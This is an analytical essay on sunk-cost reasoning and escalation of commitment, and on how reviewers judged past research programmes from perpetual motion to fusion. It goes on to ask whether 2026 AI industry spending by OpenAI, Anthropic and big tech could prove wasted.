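Economics courses didn't seem to help students ignore money they had already spent. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, one costing $100 and the other, which they expected to enjoy more, costing $50. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics. But when other students heard that they had won a free trip, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. Students' choices may therefore reflect an attraction to expensive things as well as a reluctance to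 waste money.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied whether people persist more when they are responsible for the original decision. He asked 240 business students to act as managers. Some chose which of two divisions of a company would receive extra research money, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. After hearing how each had performed, the students split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money if they heard it was doing badly and 46.0% if they heard it was doing well.

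This result has not been reliable. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran similar experiments on advertising and product design. They found no significant effect in seven comparisons covering 365 people, and in five of those comparisons, people gave slightly more money to successful divisions. They also cite a direct replication in which students gave the failing division only 46%. In *Economics and Business Review* (2021), Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers reported that another 365 people, given Staw's own scenario, simply invested more in whichever project looked more promising. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

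Even the original result doesn't prove that the students made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students didn't have enough information to tell which division would earn more from further investment, and a struggling division might have needed the money more. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, suggest that people who chose a division simply preferred it, whereas the group given no choice included people who would have preferred the other one.

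In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then let them exchange it for one that was clearly better, so there was no doubt about which choice was right. Still, 23% kept the lottery they had earned. The tendency to value things more because one owns them explained only about a third of this. The evidence as a whole suggests that some people honour sunk costs, but not that everyone does or that the effect is always as large as in the story about the plane.

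Managers may also have selfish reasons to persist. Cancelling a project can damage the career of whoever started it, while continuing postpones the blame at the company's expense. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to reduce commitment to losing projects and found that making bad outcomes less threatening was among the most effective. A funder who wants researchers to report failure early should therefore not punish them for it.

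### A defence of honouring sunk costs

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) that honouring sunk costs isn't always irrational. People can reasonably care whether past sacrifices were in vain, and whether they were may depend on what happens later. If a researcher's colleagues devoted their careers to a project, its success would give their work a significance it would otherwise lack. A researcher who cares about this has a further reason to continue.

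The stopping model can include this reason by adding to the prize. Suppose success is worth 1,000 in itself, and the funder also values redeeming past spending at the full amount spent. Success after $t$ years is then worth $1{,}000 + 20t$, and the funder should still stop eventually, but after about 17.5 years instead of 14.

Arkes and Blumer mention people who opposed ending the Vietnam War before total victory because that would waste the lives already lost. This argument is dangerous because continuing redeems past losses only if it succeeds, and otherwise adds to them. Kelly's defence also depends on whose money and values are at stake. It may give a scientist a reason to spend another year on a project, but it gives none to an investor who only wants a return.

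Past spending can matter even to a funder who feels no loyalty to it. It may have paid for equipment or knowledge that makes the project cheaper to finish, which the economist's rule already takes into account. Roberts and Weitzman note that sunk costs could also matter to a funder whose aversion to risk changes with wealth, because the spending has left them poorer.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

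In the 14-year example, the project is worth funding even though it has a 62.5% chance of using up $277 million without reaching the goal, and only a 37.5% chance of succeeding before the funder should stop. Failure alone therefore doesn't prove that the decision to fund it was bad. A funder who kept going past the stopping threshold and succeeded in year 30 would have been lucky, because by then the chance that the goal was attainable had fallen below 5%.

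Staw (1981) asked whether famous examples of people spending more on failing projects reveal real errors of decision or are "just a post hoc reconstruction of events". People remember the projects that continued and failed, but nobody sees what a cancelled project would have discovered. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish two errors in product development: persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early. A reviewer who counts only the failing projects that continued will push funders towards abandoning promising ones too early.

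To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer needs to know what evidence the funder had at the time and whether the estimates of $p$, $\lambda$, $V$ and $c$ were reasonable. A record of many projects makes this easier. If a funder backed ten independent projects like the one in the example, the chance of all ten failing would be less than 1%, so ten failures would be strong evidence of bad estimates. A single programme doesn't provide such a record, but its leaders may have made many dated forecasts, and a reviewer can check how many came true.

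## How earlier programmes were judged

Reviewers have often had to decide whether a line of research deserved more support before anyone could know whether it would succeed. They can stop a programme that would have succeeded or continue one that never will. Six well-known cases, from perpetual motion to nuclear fusion, include examples of both mistakes, but fewer clear ones than is commonly thought.

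### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine would do work for ever without using anything up. Inventors spent centuries and much of their own money trying to build one, and some respected scholars thought it possible. *Mechanical Appliances and Novelties of Construction* (Hiscox, 1927) lists Bishop Wilkins and Bernoulli among them. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining such machines.

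The immediate cause of the Academy's ban was a paper on squaring the circle, which means using a ruler and compasses to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. The author, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, claimed that π was 256/81, and his calculation treated the square root of a number as an eighth of it. Jacob (2005) recounts in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* that the Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686. Its members complained that examining them took up a great deal of time "without any fruit". They voted to examine no more of them, and also to stop examining papers on trisecting an angle and perpetual motion.

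The Academy gave four reasons for refusing papers on squaring the circle. Earlier mathematicians had proved a closely related construction impossible, seventy years of corrections had failed to discourage the authors, many people wrongly believed that governments had promised a large prize, and the obsession had ruined families. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the harm to families, since only about ten of some 150 authors behaved unreasonably. The rumour of a prize persisted after the ban, and Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* (1852) reports that an American consul wrote to the Academy about it on behalf of a fellow citizen.

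The Academy had no complete proof that either goal was impossible. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that the circle cannot be squared. Physicists in 1775 could argue against perpetual motion from the conservation of "living force", a forerunner of kinetic energy, but Katzir (2019), in *Employment Before Formulation*, notes that they accepted this law only for mechanical systems without friction. An early encyclopedia entry, *Perpetual Movement*, accordingly says only that there is "reason to think" such a movement is impossible. Hermann von Helmholtz extended the conservation of energy to the whole of physics in 1847. Soon afterwards, physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics, which also rules out machines that would turn heat from the sea or the air into work without anything colder.

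Calling this a proof is slightly misleading, because the failures were part of the evidence for the laws. Planck's 1887 monograph *The principle of the conservation of energy*, published in English in 2024, traces the principle to what people had learned from laborious and costly attempts at perpetual motion. Some scientists had already used this lesson. Around 1600 Simon Stevin imagined a loop of heavy chain hanging over a triangular wedge. If the chain began to slide, it would slide for ever, because each link would move into the place of the next and the arrangement would never change. Stevin thought this was impossible, so he concluded that the chain must balance, and from that he derived the law for weights on a slope.

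The Paris Academy of Sciences' 1775 decision to stop examining perpetual motion machines was sound given what people knew at the time. Inventors had a long record of failure, and there was a good theoretical argument against the mechanical devices that most of them proposed. A mistake would also have done little harm, since anyone with a working machine could have shown it to somebody else.

### Machine translation and ALPAC

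The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency spent about a decade and roughly $20 million on machine translation, mainly of Russian scientific texts. In 1964 the director of the National Science Foundation asked for a review, and the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost, from a buyer's point of view. John Carroll had readers rate sentences from human and machine translations for how intelligible they were and how much of the original they conveyed, and the human translations did better. Hutchins (1996) thinks that this study, in an appendix, has been as influential as the 34-page report.

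A computer's unedited translation was cheap to produce but slow to read, so its true cost grew with the number of readers. According to Pangeanic, a translation company, ALPAC found that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers. In an invented example, if a machine saves $40 on a document but wastes $2 of each reader's time, 20 readers use up the saving. An editor could correct the output first, but ALPAC admitted that it couldn't assess how difficult or expensive this would be. That was a serious gap, because only edited output came close to being useful. ALPAC also found that the government had no shortage of translators, so there was little urgency.

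The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It recommended more research on computational linguistics and on tools for human translators, but government support for machine translation itself largely ended. Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions with projects, and thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Pangeanic thinks the report's effect has been exaggerated, since work continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere.

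Machine translation recovered within a decade or so. In the 1970s the US Air Force and the European Commission adopted a system called Systran, and a Canadian program began translating weather forecasts. Around 1990 researchers at IBM had computers learn from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament instead of giving them written grammatical rules. Google later applied statistical methods too, and by 2016 its service was translating more than 100 billion words a day.

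ALPAC was therefore right about the near future. It's much harder to say whether the cuts delayed the eventual success. The methods that worked needed millions of translated sentences in digital form and much faster computers, and neither existed in 1966. Another twenty years of hand-written rules might have achieved little, but at about $2 million a year they would have cost only $40 million. In the stopping model, a cost that small and a prize as large as cheap translation between most of the world's languages would justify continuing even with a very low chance of success. ALPAC's criterion suited decisions about buying machine translations, but it was too narrow for deciding whether to fund research.

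### The Lighthill report

British AI research had no single budget or deadline. McCarthy writes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, which funded most university science, wanted help deciding which grants to approve. Flowers turned to the hydrodynamicist Sir James Lighthill, partly because of bitter disputes within the AI department at Edinburgh. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

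Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for industry, and Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Both had clear purposes, and he expected them to do fairly well. Category B, chiefly the building of robots, was supposed to connect the other two, and he thought it had failed. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected researchers to abandon Category B within 25 years.

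Lighthill's main technical argument was about combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets larger. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has to consider 35⁴ sequences, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight moves ahead takes more than two trillion. Programs avoided the explosion only when people gave them detailed knowledge of the problem, so Lighthill doubted that general methods would ever work outside small, artificial domains.

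The council published the survey with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and the contributors disagreed sharply about what AI was for. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland thought that category B, the study of how any system could behave intelligently, was a subject in its own right, and so should not have to be justified by its usefulness to the other two. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI's main contribution would be to psychology, and suggested the name "cognitive science". Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh group had built a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, defended the work. Roger Needham was closer to Lighthill, and disliked the label "artificial intelligence" because it covered such a mixture of activities. John McCarthy agreed with Sutherland's main point, and complained that the three categories left no room for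 the study of problem-solving itself, which he considered the field's main scientific activity.

The council afterwards concentrated its support on a few universities, and British AI was short of funding for a decade. Combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle, as AI researchers already knew, and it still makes blind search impractical. But Lighthill had shown only that the general methods of 1973 could not overcome it. With faster computers and better ways of choosing which moves to examine, a chess program beat the world champion in 1997, a year before the end of the 25 years his forecast covered. Later programs learned which moves looked promising, so people no longer had to supply that knowledge. His pessimism about household robots has proved more accurate, since they took far longer.

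### Neural networks after 1969

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose work the US Navy funded, presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks could not do.

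The best-known example is "exclusive or", a rule that gives the answer 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise gives 0. The simplest kind of perceptron multiplies the inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, $t$. To follow the rule, it would need

$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

These conditions contradict one another. If both weights exceed $t$, their sum exceeds $2t$, which is at least $t$ because $t$ is not negative. Therefore, no amount of training can teach the perceptron this rule.

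Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. If that unit, $h$, is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the network can output 1 whenever $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$ exceeds 0.5. Minsky and Papert knew that larger networks could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them, and the two men judged on intuition that extending the research to more layers would be "sterile". Their theorems were correct, but their guess about larger networks, which mattered more, turned out to be wrong.

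No committee closed the early neural network programme. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) follows three groups whose work on it ended. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved towards signal processing, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, including Nils Nilsson, turned to symbolic AI, and the third group's leader, Frank Rosenblatt, died in 1971. In the abstract of a later paper, Olazaran contends that people came to believe Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* had ended the debate because this belief justified how symbolic AI's supporters were already distributing money and authority. Papert (1988) also complained that the popular account gave him a part in a "romantic story" with overtones of a fairytale.

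Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, especially after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how useful backpropagation could be. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much to change each weight, including those in the middle layers. Neural networks became the basis of modern AI, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

This is the clearest of the six cases of people giving up too early. Still, the lost years may have mattered less than they seem to. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an article on LessWrong, points out that large networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon at the time. An earlier start could have produced better training methods, but it probably would not have brought today's language models twenty years sooner.

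### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would run many processors in parallel and draw conclusions by formal logic. The planned speed was 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, and according to early descriptions, the project's programs would understand speech and translate between languages with 90% accuracy. The government spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the exchange rates of the early 1990s.

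Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project had much clearer targets than most AI research, but not all of them were about usefulness. Its engineers built working parallel machines and, by their own account, reached the range of speeds they had aimed for, so the ministry and the institute that ran the project presented it as a research success. Outside reviewers judged the machines by what they could do for customers and were much less impressed. Nobody had produced the promised translator, ordinary workstations had become fast enough to compete with the special hardware, and few companies wanted to program in the project's logic languages. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

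Supporters pointed to by-products instead. The project had trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists, and researchers later used its theorem-proving software to answer some open questions in algebra. The project also frightened other governments into spending money. Britain's Alvey programme, which began in 1983 with a budget of £350 million, restored much of the support AI had lost after Lighthill's report. These benefits are real, but nobody would have approved $400 million for them at the start. A fair assessment would also compare them with what the same researchers could have achieved on other work.

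The original criterion was only partly sound. A target for inferences per second is easy to check, but it measures progress towards intelligent machines only if faster logic is what they lack. The planners assumed this from the beginning and had no way to test it. The fixed term did work, since the main project ended on schedule and a small follow-up lasted only until the middle of the decade.

### Controlled fusion

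Nuclear fusion powers the Sun, and the hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could cause it, so physics does not rule out fusion energy. It is still unknown whether anyone can control the reaction well enough to run a power station, and what the electricity would cost. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that a way to control it would be found within two decades. A US law of 1980 set the goal of a demonstration plant by about the year 2000, though Congress never provided the money. The partners in ITER, a large international reactor in France, first expected to switch it on in 2016, but now plan to start research in 2034 and to use full fusion fuel in 2039. Governments have spent tens of billions of dollars on fusion over seven decades.

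Reviewers have nevertheless kept recommending that the work continue, mainly because physicists can measure progress. The fuel has to be hot and dense enough for long enough to release useful energy. Between the late 1960s and the 1990s, the best experiments increased the product of density, temperature and confinement time roughly ten-thousandfold. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies recommended aiming for a pilot plant between 2035 and 2040.

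On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California achieved ignition, about ten years later than its managers had planned. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target containing fuel, and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target.

A power plant would have to meet a much harder standard. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that one shot. A plant that turned the 3.15 megajoules into electricity with 40% efficiency would have recovered about 1.3 megajoules, less than half of one per cent of what the lasers used. Better lasers would help a great deal, but even if they were 10% efficient, each shot would need to release 25 times the laser energy to break even, since 25 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 1. The facility's best result by 2025 was about four times the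 laser energy. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, using cheap fuel capsules, whereas the facility fires about once a day. Its designers never meant it to run like a power station, because it exists mainly for nuclear weapons research.

Ignition is therefore good evidence that the physics works, but very weak evidence about cost. Missed dates are also evidence, but some forecasts assumed budgets that never came, and missing those dates is better evidence about the planners than about the science.

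### The two errors

| Programme and goal | Years and money | Judge and criterion | Verdict | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion: work from nothing | Centuries; mostly private money | Paris Academy: past failures, mechanics and wasted time | Examine no more machines (1775) | Thermodynamics ruled it out |
| Machine translation: usable translation without human help | About 10 years; roughly $20 million | ALPAC: cost and quality compared with human translators | No early prospect of success (1966) | Widely used, mostly through new methods |
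| British AI: general methods and robots | No fixed term or single budget | Lighthill: results so far and combinatorial explosion | Category B had failed (1973) | Chess programs overcame the obstacle; robots were slower |
| Neural networks: machines that learn | From 1958; modest grants | Minsky and Papert: proofs about simple networks | Larger networks probably "sterile" (1969) | Became the basis of modern AI |
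| Fifth Generation: computers that reason | 1982–1992; over ¥50 billion | Its ministry: technical targets; outsiders: practical use | A research success, or a commercial failure | Specialised machines abandoned; some by-products |
| Fusion: affordable electricity | Seven decades; tens of billions of dollars | Public review panels: measured progress in physics | Continue | Ignition in 2022; no power plant |

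Neural networks are a clear case of stopping too early. Machine translation and British AI are less clear cases, because the methods that reviewers criticised were mostly not the ones that succeeded. Inventors of perpetual motion machines continued too long, many of them well past 1775. The Fifth Generation project is a milder example of the same error, since its managers could have changed course when ordinary computers caught up, but its fixed term limited the loss. Fusion research could still turn out to be another example, or it could succeed after a long wait.

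The reviewers who went wrong had usually found a real weakness in one method and then lowered their expectations for the whole goal. Minsky and Papert's theorems covered simple networks, and Lighthill's argument covered general search. Hubert Dreyfus's objections to rule-based AI could easily lead to the same mistake. The Academy avoided it because the argument from mechanics applied to every mechanical design, including ones nobody had yet proposed. A reviewer who concludes only that present methods are failing should also say what new method or result would justify looking again. None of these reviewers did this in any detail, and researchers who later had a better idea had to overcome the old verdict first.

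Stopping a research programme too early does less lasting damage when a few supporters can afford to continue it. Some researchers could keep working on neural networks with small grants in the 1970s, but grants of that size could not pay for a fusion reactor like ITER.

These cases can't show how often reviewers are right. Historians and AI researchers retell ALPAC, Lighthill and *Perceptrons* because the fields recovered. Suppose reviewers closed 100 programmes and three later succeeded. Those three would become famous, most of the other 97 would be forgotten, and a reader of the histories might conclude that closing a programme is usually a mistake. To find the real rate, somebody would have to list every programme that a funder reviewed in a given period and follow them all for decades. Even that wouldn't show what the closed programmes might have achieved with continued funding.

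## Whether current AI spending could prove wasted

Governments have spent tens of billions of dollars on fusion over seven decades. Four technology companies now spend more than that every three months, largely on data centres for AI. Whether the AI spending proves wasted depends on four separate questions: whether anyone reaches AGI or superintelligence, what the by-products are worth, what the money and people would have achieved elsewhere, and whether the spending was reasonable given what the decision-makers knew at the time. Whether it causes harm is a further question, because a superintelligence could repay its investors and still be a disaster.

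### What the companies spend and earn

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' plans for the whole year total $720–740 billion, including some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from investor documents and unnamed sources. In February it told investors to expect to spend about $600 billion on computing power, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* cites people familiar with the company's finances, who said it would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Tom's Hardware's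 *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* reports that OpenAI used $8 billion in 2025 and had planned to use $25 billion in 2026. It adds that the company had over $100 billion in reserve at the end of September, so it is not about to run out.

Anthropic has published much more, because it had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November. The table compares the two companies in the third quarter of 2026. The OpenAI figures come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* and Dina's (2026) *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

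| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | About $13.5 billion | About $0.6 billion |
| Basis | Press reports of figures given to investors | Company disclosure |

OpenAI's loss falls to $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis. Anthropic's much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is easy to misread. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can swap these notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

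The other number is OpenAI's annual revenue. In September, Axios put it at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that one of Reuters' sources gave an annual pace of $50 billion in October, with $70 billion projected only for the end of the year. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, so the September report looks too high.

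### Why nobody can say what AGI costs

No published account separates spending on AGI or superintelligence from spending on current products. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much of it goes to training, research and customers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Free access to its Claude models took at most another $0.6 billion, which leaves at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use.

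That $5.9 billion was not spent only on pursuing AGI, because the same training run produces both the next product and the next step towards AGI, and no formula can show how much of the cost was for each. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes the prospectus as saying that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would probably lose many of its customers to rivals.

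A company could instead estimate how much spending it would cut if it gave up on AGI but wanted to keep its customers. No company has published such an estimate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. If that reading is right, Anthropic believes it will lose to its competitors without recursive self-improvement, so it might cut almost nothing.

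### By-products and alternatives

ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so more than a billion people use it each week without paying. Whatever they gain from it hardly shows up in OpenAI's revenue, which makes revenue a poor measure of the by-products' value to the public.

Revenue can also exaggerate that value, because customers pay for what they hope to gain. Anthropic's existing customers pay it about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, but OnlyCFO doubts that most of them have seen their own sales grow faster or their costs fall. Companies may need more time to reorganise their work, or AI may be less useful than its buyers expected.

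The value of the by-products also has to exceed what the same resources could have produced elsewhere. For scale, the four companies' spending for 2026 is about 15 times the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research. Meta's shareholders would not have given the money to medical research, however. They would more likely have received dividends or paid for some other expansion of the business, so the fair comparison for investors is with the return on those alternatives.

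Skilled people are harder to replace than money. An engineer who spends five years making language models faster can't spend those years on batteries or on the world models that Yann LeCun prefers. If language models turn out to be a dead end, rival approaches will have lost engineers' time as well as funding.

### Reaching the goal and recovering the money

Whether a research programme reaches its goal does not determine whether its investors make money. If the AI industry has invested several trillion dollars by 2032, for example, its investors could lose heavily even if it has built AGI, or profit even if it hasn't.

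| | Investors recover their money | Investors lose their money |
|---|---|---|
| AGI reached | One company's system can do most office work, and its rivals are years behind | Four companies and a free model reach AGI within months of one another, and prices fall to the cost of running it |
| AGI missed | Models still can't learn on the job, but programmers, lawyers and hospitals pay for them every month | Customers decide that small, cheap models are good enough, and large data centres stand half empty |

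If several companies reach AGI at once, investors lose money but the public gets AGI cheaply, so it would be odd to call the spending wasted. This outcome is quite plausible, since OpenAI has already cut prices to win customers from Anthropic. If AGI never arrives but the products sell, the research programme has failed by its own standard, but sales of its by-products have paid for it. The spending is clearly wasted only if AGI never arrives and the products don't sell, and even then the loss would be smaller if the models and methods remained useful.

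People who disagree about definitions could also put the same events in different rows, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra shows.

### The case that it is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay far more for assets than the assets will ever earn. The technology may still be useful, so having satisfied users doesn't rule out a bubble.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Suppose that all the four companies' $730 billion went into data centres, that the equipment lasts five years and that the buildings last twenty. The assets bought in 2026 would then lose about $124 billion in value a year, before anyone paid for electricity or staff or earned a return. Another year of spending at the same rate would double that figure. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year in the third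 quarter. They are not the only customers for the capacity, but that revenue also has to cover their other costs.

Anthropic will have to pay for much of the computing it has ordered even if demand falls short. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's prospectus and finds that the company can't cancel 70% of them. Tom's Hardware includes more agreements and gets about $800 billion. It estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity.

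Some of the demand may also be less independent than it looks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Amazon's investment can therefore return to it as cloud revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, and over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticise Anthropic for not publishing how much it pays each of these three companies or earns through each. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how far a problem at one company would spread to the others.

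Growth is also slowing in the businesses that finance the boom. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Google's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters and that Alphabet, its owner, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. If investors refused to provide more money, laboratories would buy less computing power, cloud companies would have capacity they couldn't sell, and chip orders would fall. The Information has already reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips.

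Share prices are weaker evidence because they reflect investors' hopes and fears, and they have moved in both directions. The Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut on 19 November, but Anthropic's shares rose 17% that day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

### The case that the products justify the cost

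Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that AI can pay for itself without AGI. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and payments to partners. Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment, and it says customers want more computing power than it can supply.

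These figures make the $103 billion a year in computing bills look less alarming. About 19% of revenue goes to marketing and partners, so revenue of $127 billion a year would cover the computing bills, though not the staff. That is nearly twice the third quarter's annual pace, but revenue grew 45% in that quarter alone, and two more quarters of such growth would be enough. About $37 billion of the yearly bills is for a contract with SpaceXAI, which Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Without that contract, Anthropic would need only about $81 billion a year in revenue to cover its remaining computing bills, a fifth more than its recent pace.

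High margins on serving customers leave out the cost of developing the models. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research and development spending as a cost of current products would lower Anthropic's gross margin for the half-year to about 55%. That is still healthy, but the choice to count half is arbitrary.

Defenders can reply that models go out of date quickly because rivals keep releasing better ones. If progress stopped for everyone, each company could cut its research and sell the same model for years. This is a good reply to the claim that the products can't survive without AGI, but the companies still might not make a profit. Free models would catch up too, and competition could force companies to pass most of the savings on to customers.

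The case is much weaker for OpenAI, which spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, but still expects to use up $40 billion of cash. Cloud companies fall in between. Google's cloud sales more than doubled in a year and its cloud profits more than tripled, but neither figure shows whether the latest data centres will earn back their cost.

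On present evidence, AI products can support a very large business without AGI. Whether they can support the current level of investment depends on revenue growing quickly for several more years, and nobody has shown that it will.

### Railways, cables and chips

Advocates often answer the bubble argument with the history of railways. In 1846, the British Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of new line. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies abandoned many of their plans. But Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, and trains still use many of the routes.

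Telecom companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with listed assets of about $22 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the company at about $400 million. The cables still worked, and the new owner could profit while charging customers much less than the original investors needed, so some of the wealth those investors lost passed to later users.

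The comparison with cables fails for most of what AI companies buy. A cable can lie unused for ten years and then carry traffic, but technology companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. Of $100 billion spent on data centres, about $80 billion goes on equipment. If a slump lasted five years, anyone who bought a data centre at the end of it would get useful buildings and power connections, but the chips would be old and expensive to run compared with new ones. The public would benefit from the chips only if somebody used them during the slump.

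Some of the investment might outlast the chips. Trained models don't wear out, and people can run them on cheaper hardware later, although the newest models have kept their commercial value for only a few months. Better training methods could stay useful for decades, as backpropagation has, so they are probably more like the railway lines than the chips are.

### Dates that could count against the programme

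Losing the money wouldn't prove that the decision to spend it was unreasonable, especially if investors could have stopped once the evidence turned against the project. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI allows it to stop, but its contract with Google runs until July 2033 and requires a minimum payment regardless of use. Competition makes restraint harder, because each company may have good reason to build even when together they are building too much. British railway companies had the same problem when they planned competing lines between the same towns.

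Dated forecasts let reviewers check whether decision-makers' expectations were reasonable. Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2026 falls due first.

| Date | Commitment or forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | OpenAI earns $105 billion and uses up $40 billion of cash | Much lower revenue or much heavier spending |
| 2027 | Anthropic says AI could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds | Long tasks still fail without frequent help |
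| March 2028 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | People still have to direct most of the research |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | Hassabis expects AGI | Systems still lack continual learning or consistency |
| 2031–2036 | Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases | Few new cures, or cures that owe little to AI |

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is the most useful of these, because the company set it for itself and it concerns the work that is supposed to lead to superintelligence. But OpenAI may also be the one to judge whether it has met the target. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. It based this claim on its own measurements, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. An outside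 body could make the 2028 target a fairer test by choosing the research problems now and limiting how much help people may give.

If OpenAI missed its March 2028 target, that would be weak evidence that AGI is impossible, but much stronger evidence that the company had overestimated its methods. Reviewers would also have to allow for any deliberate slowdown on safety grounds, since a pause in training could cause a miss regardless of what the methods can do.
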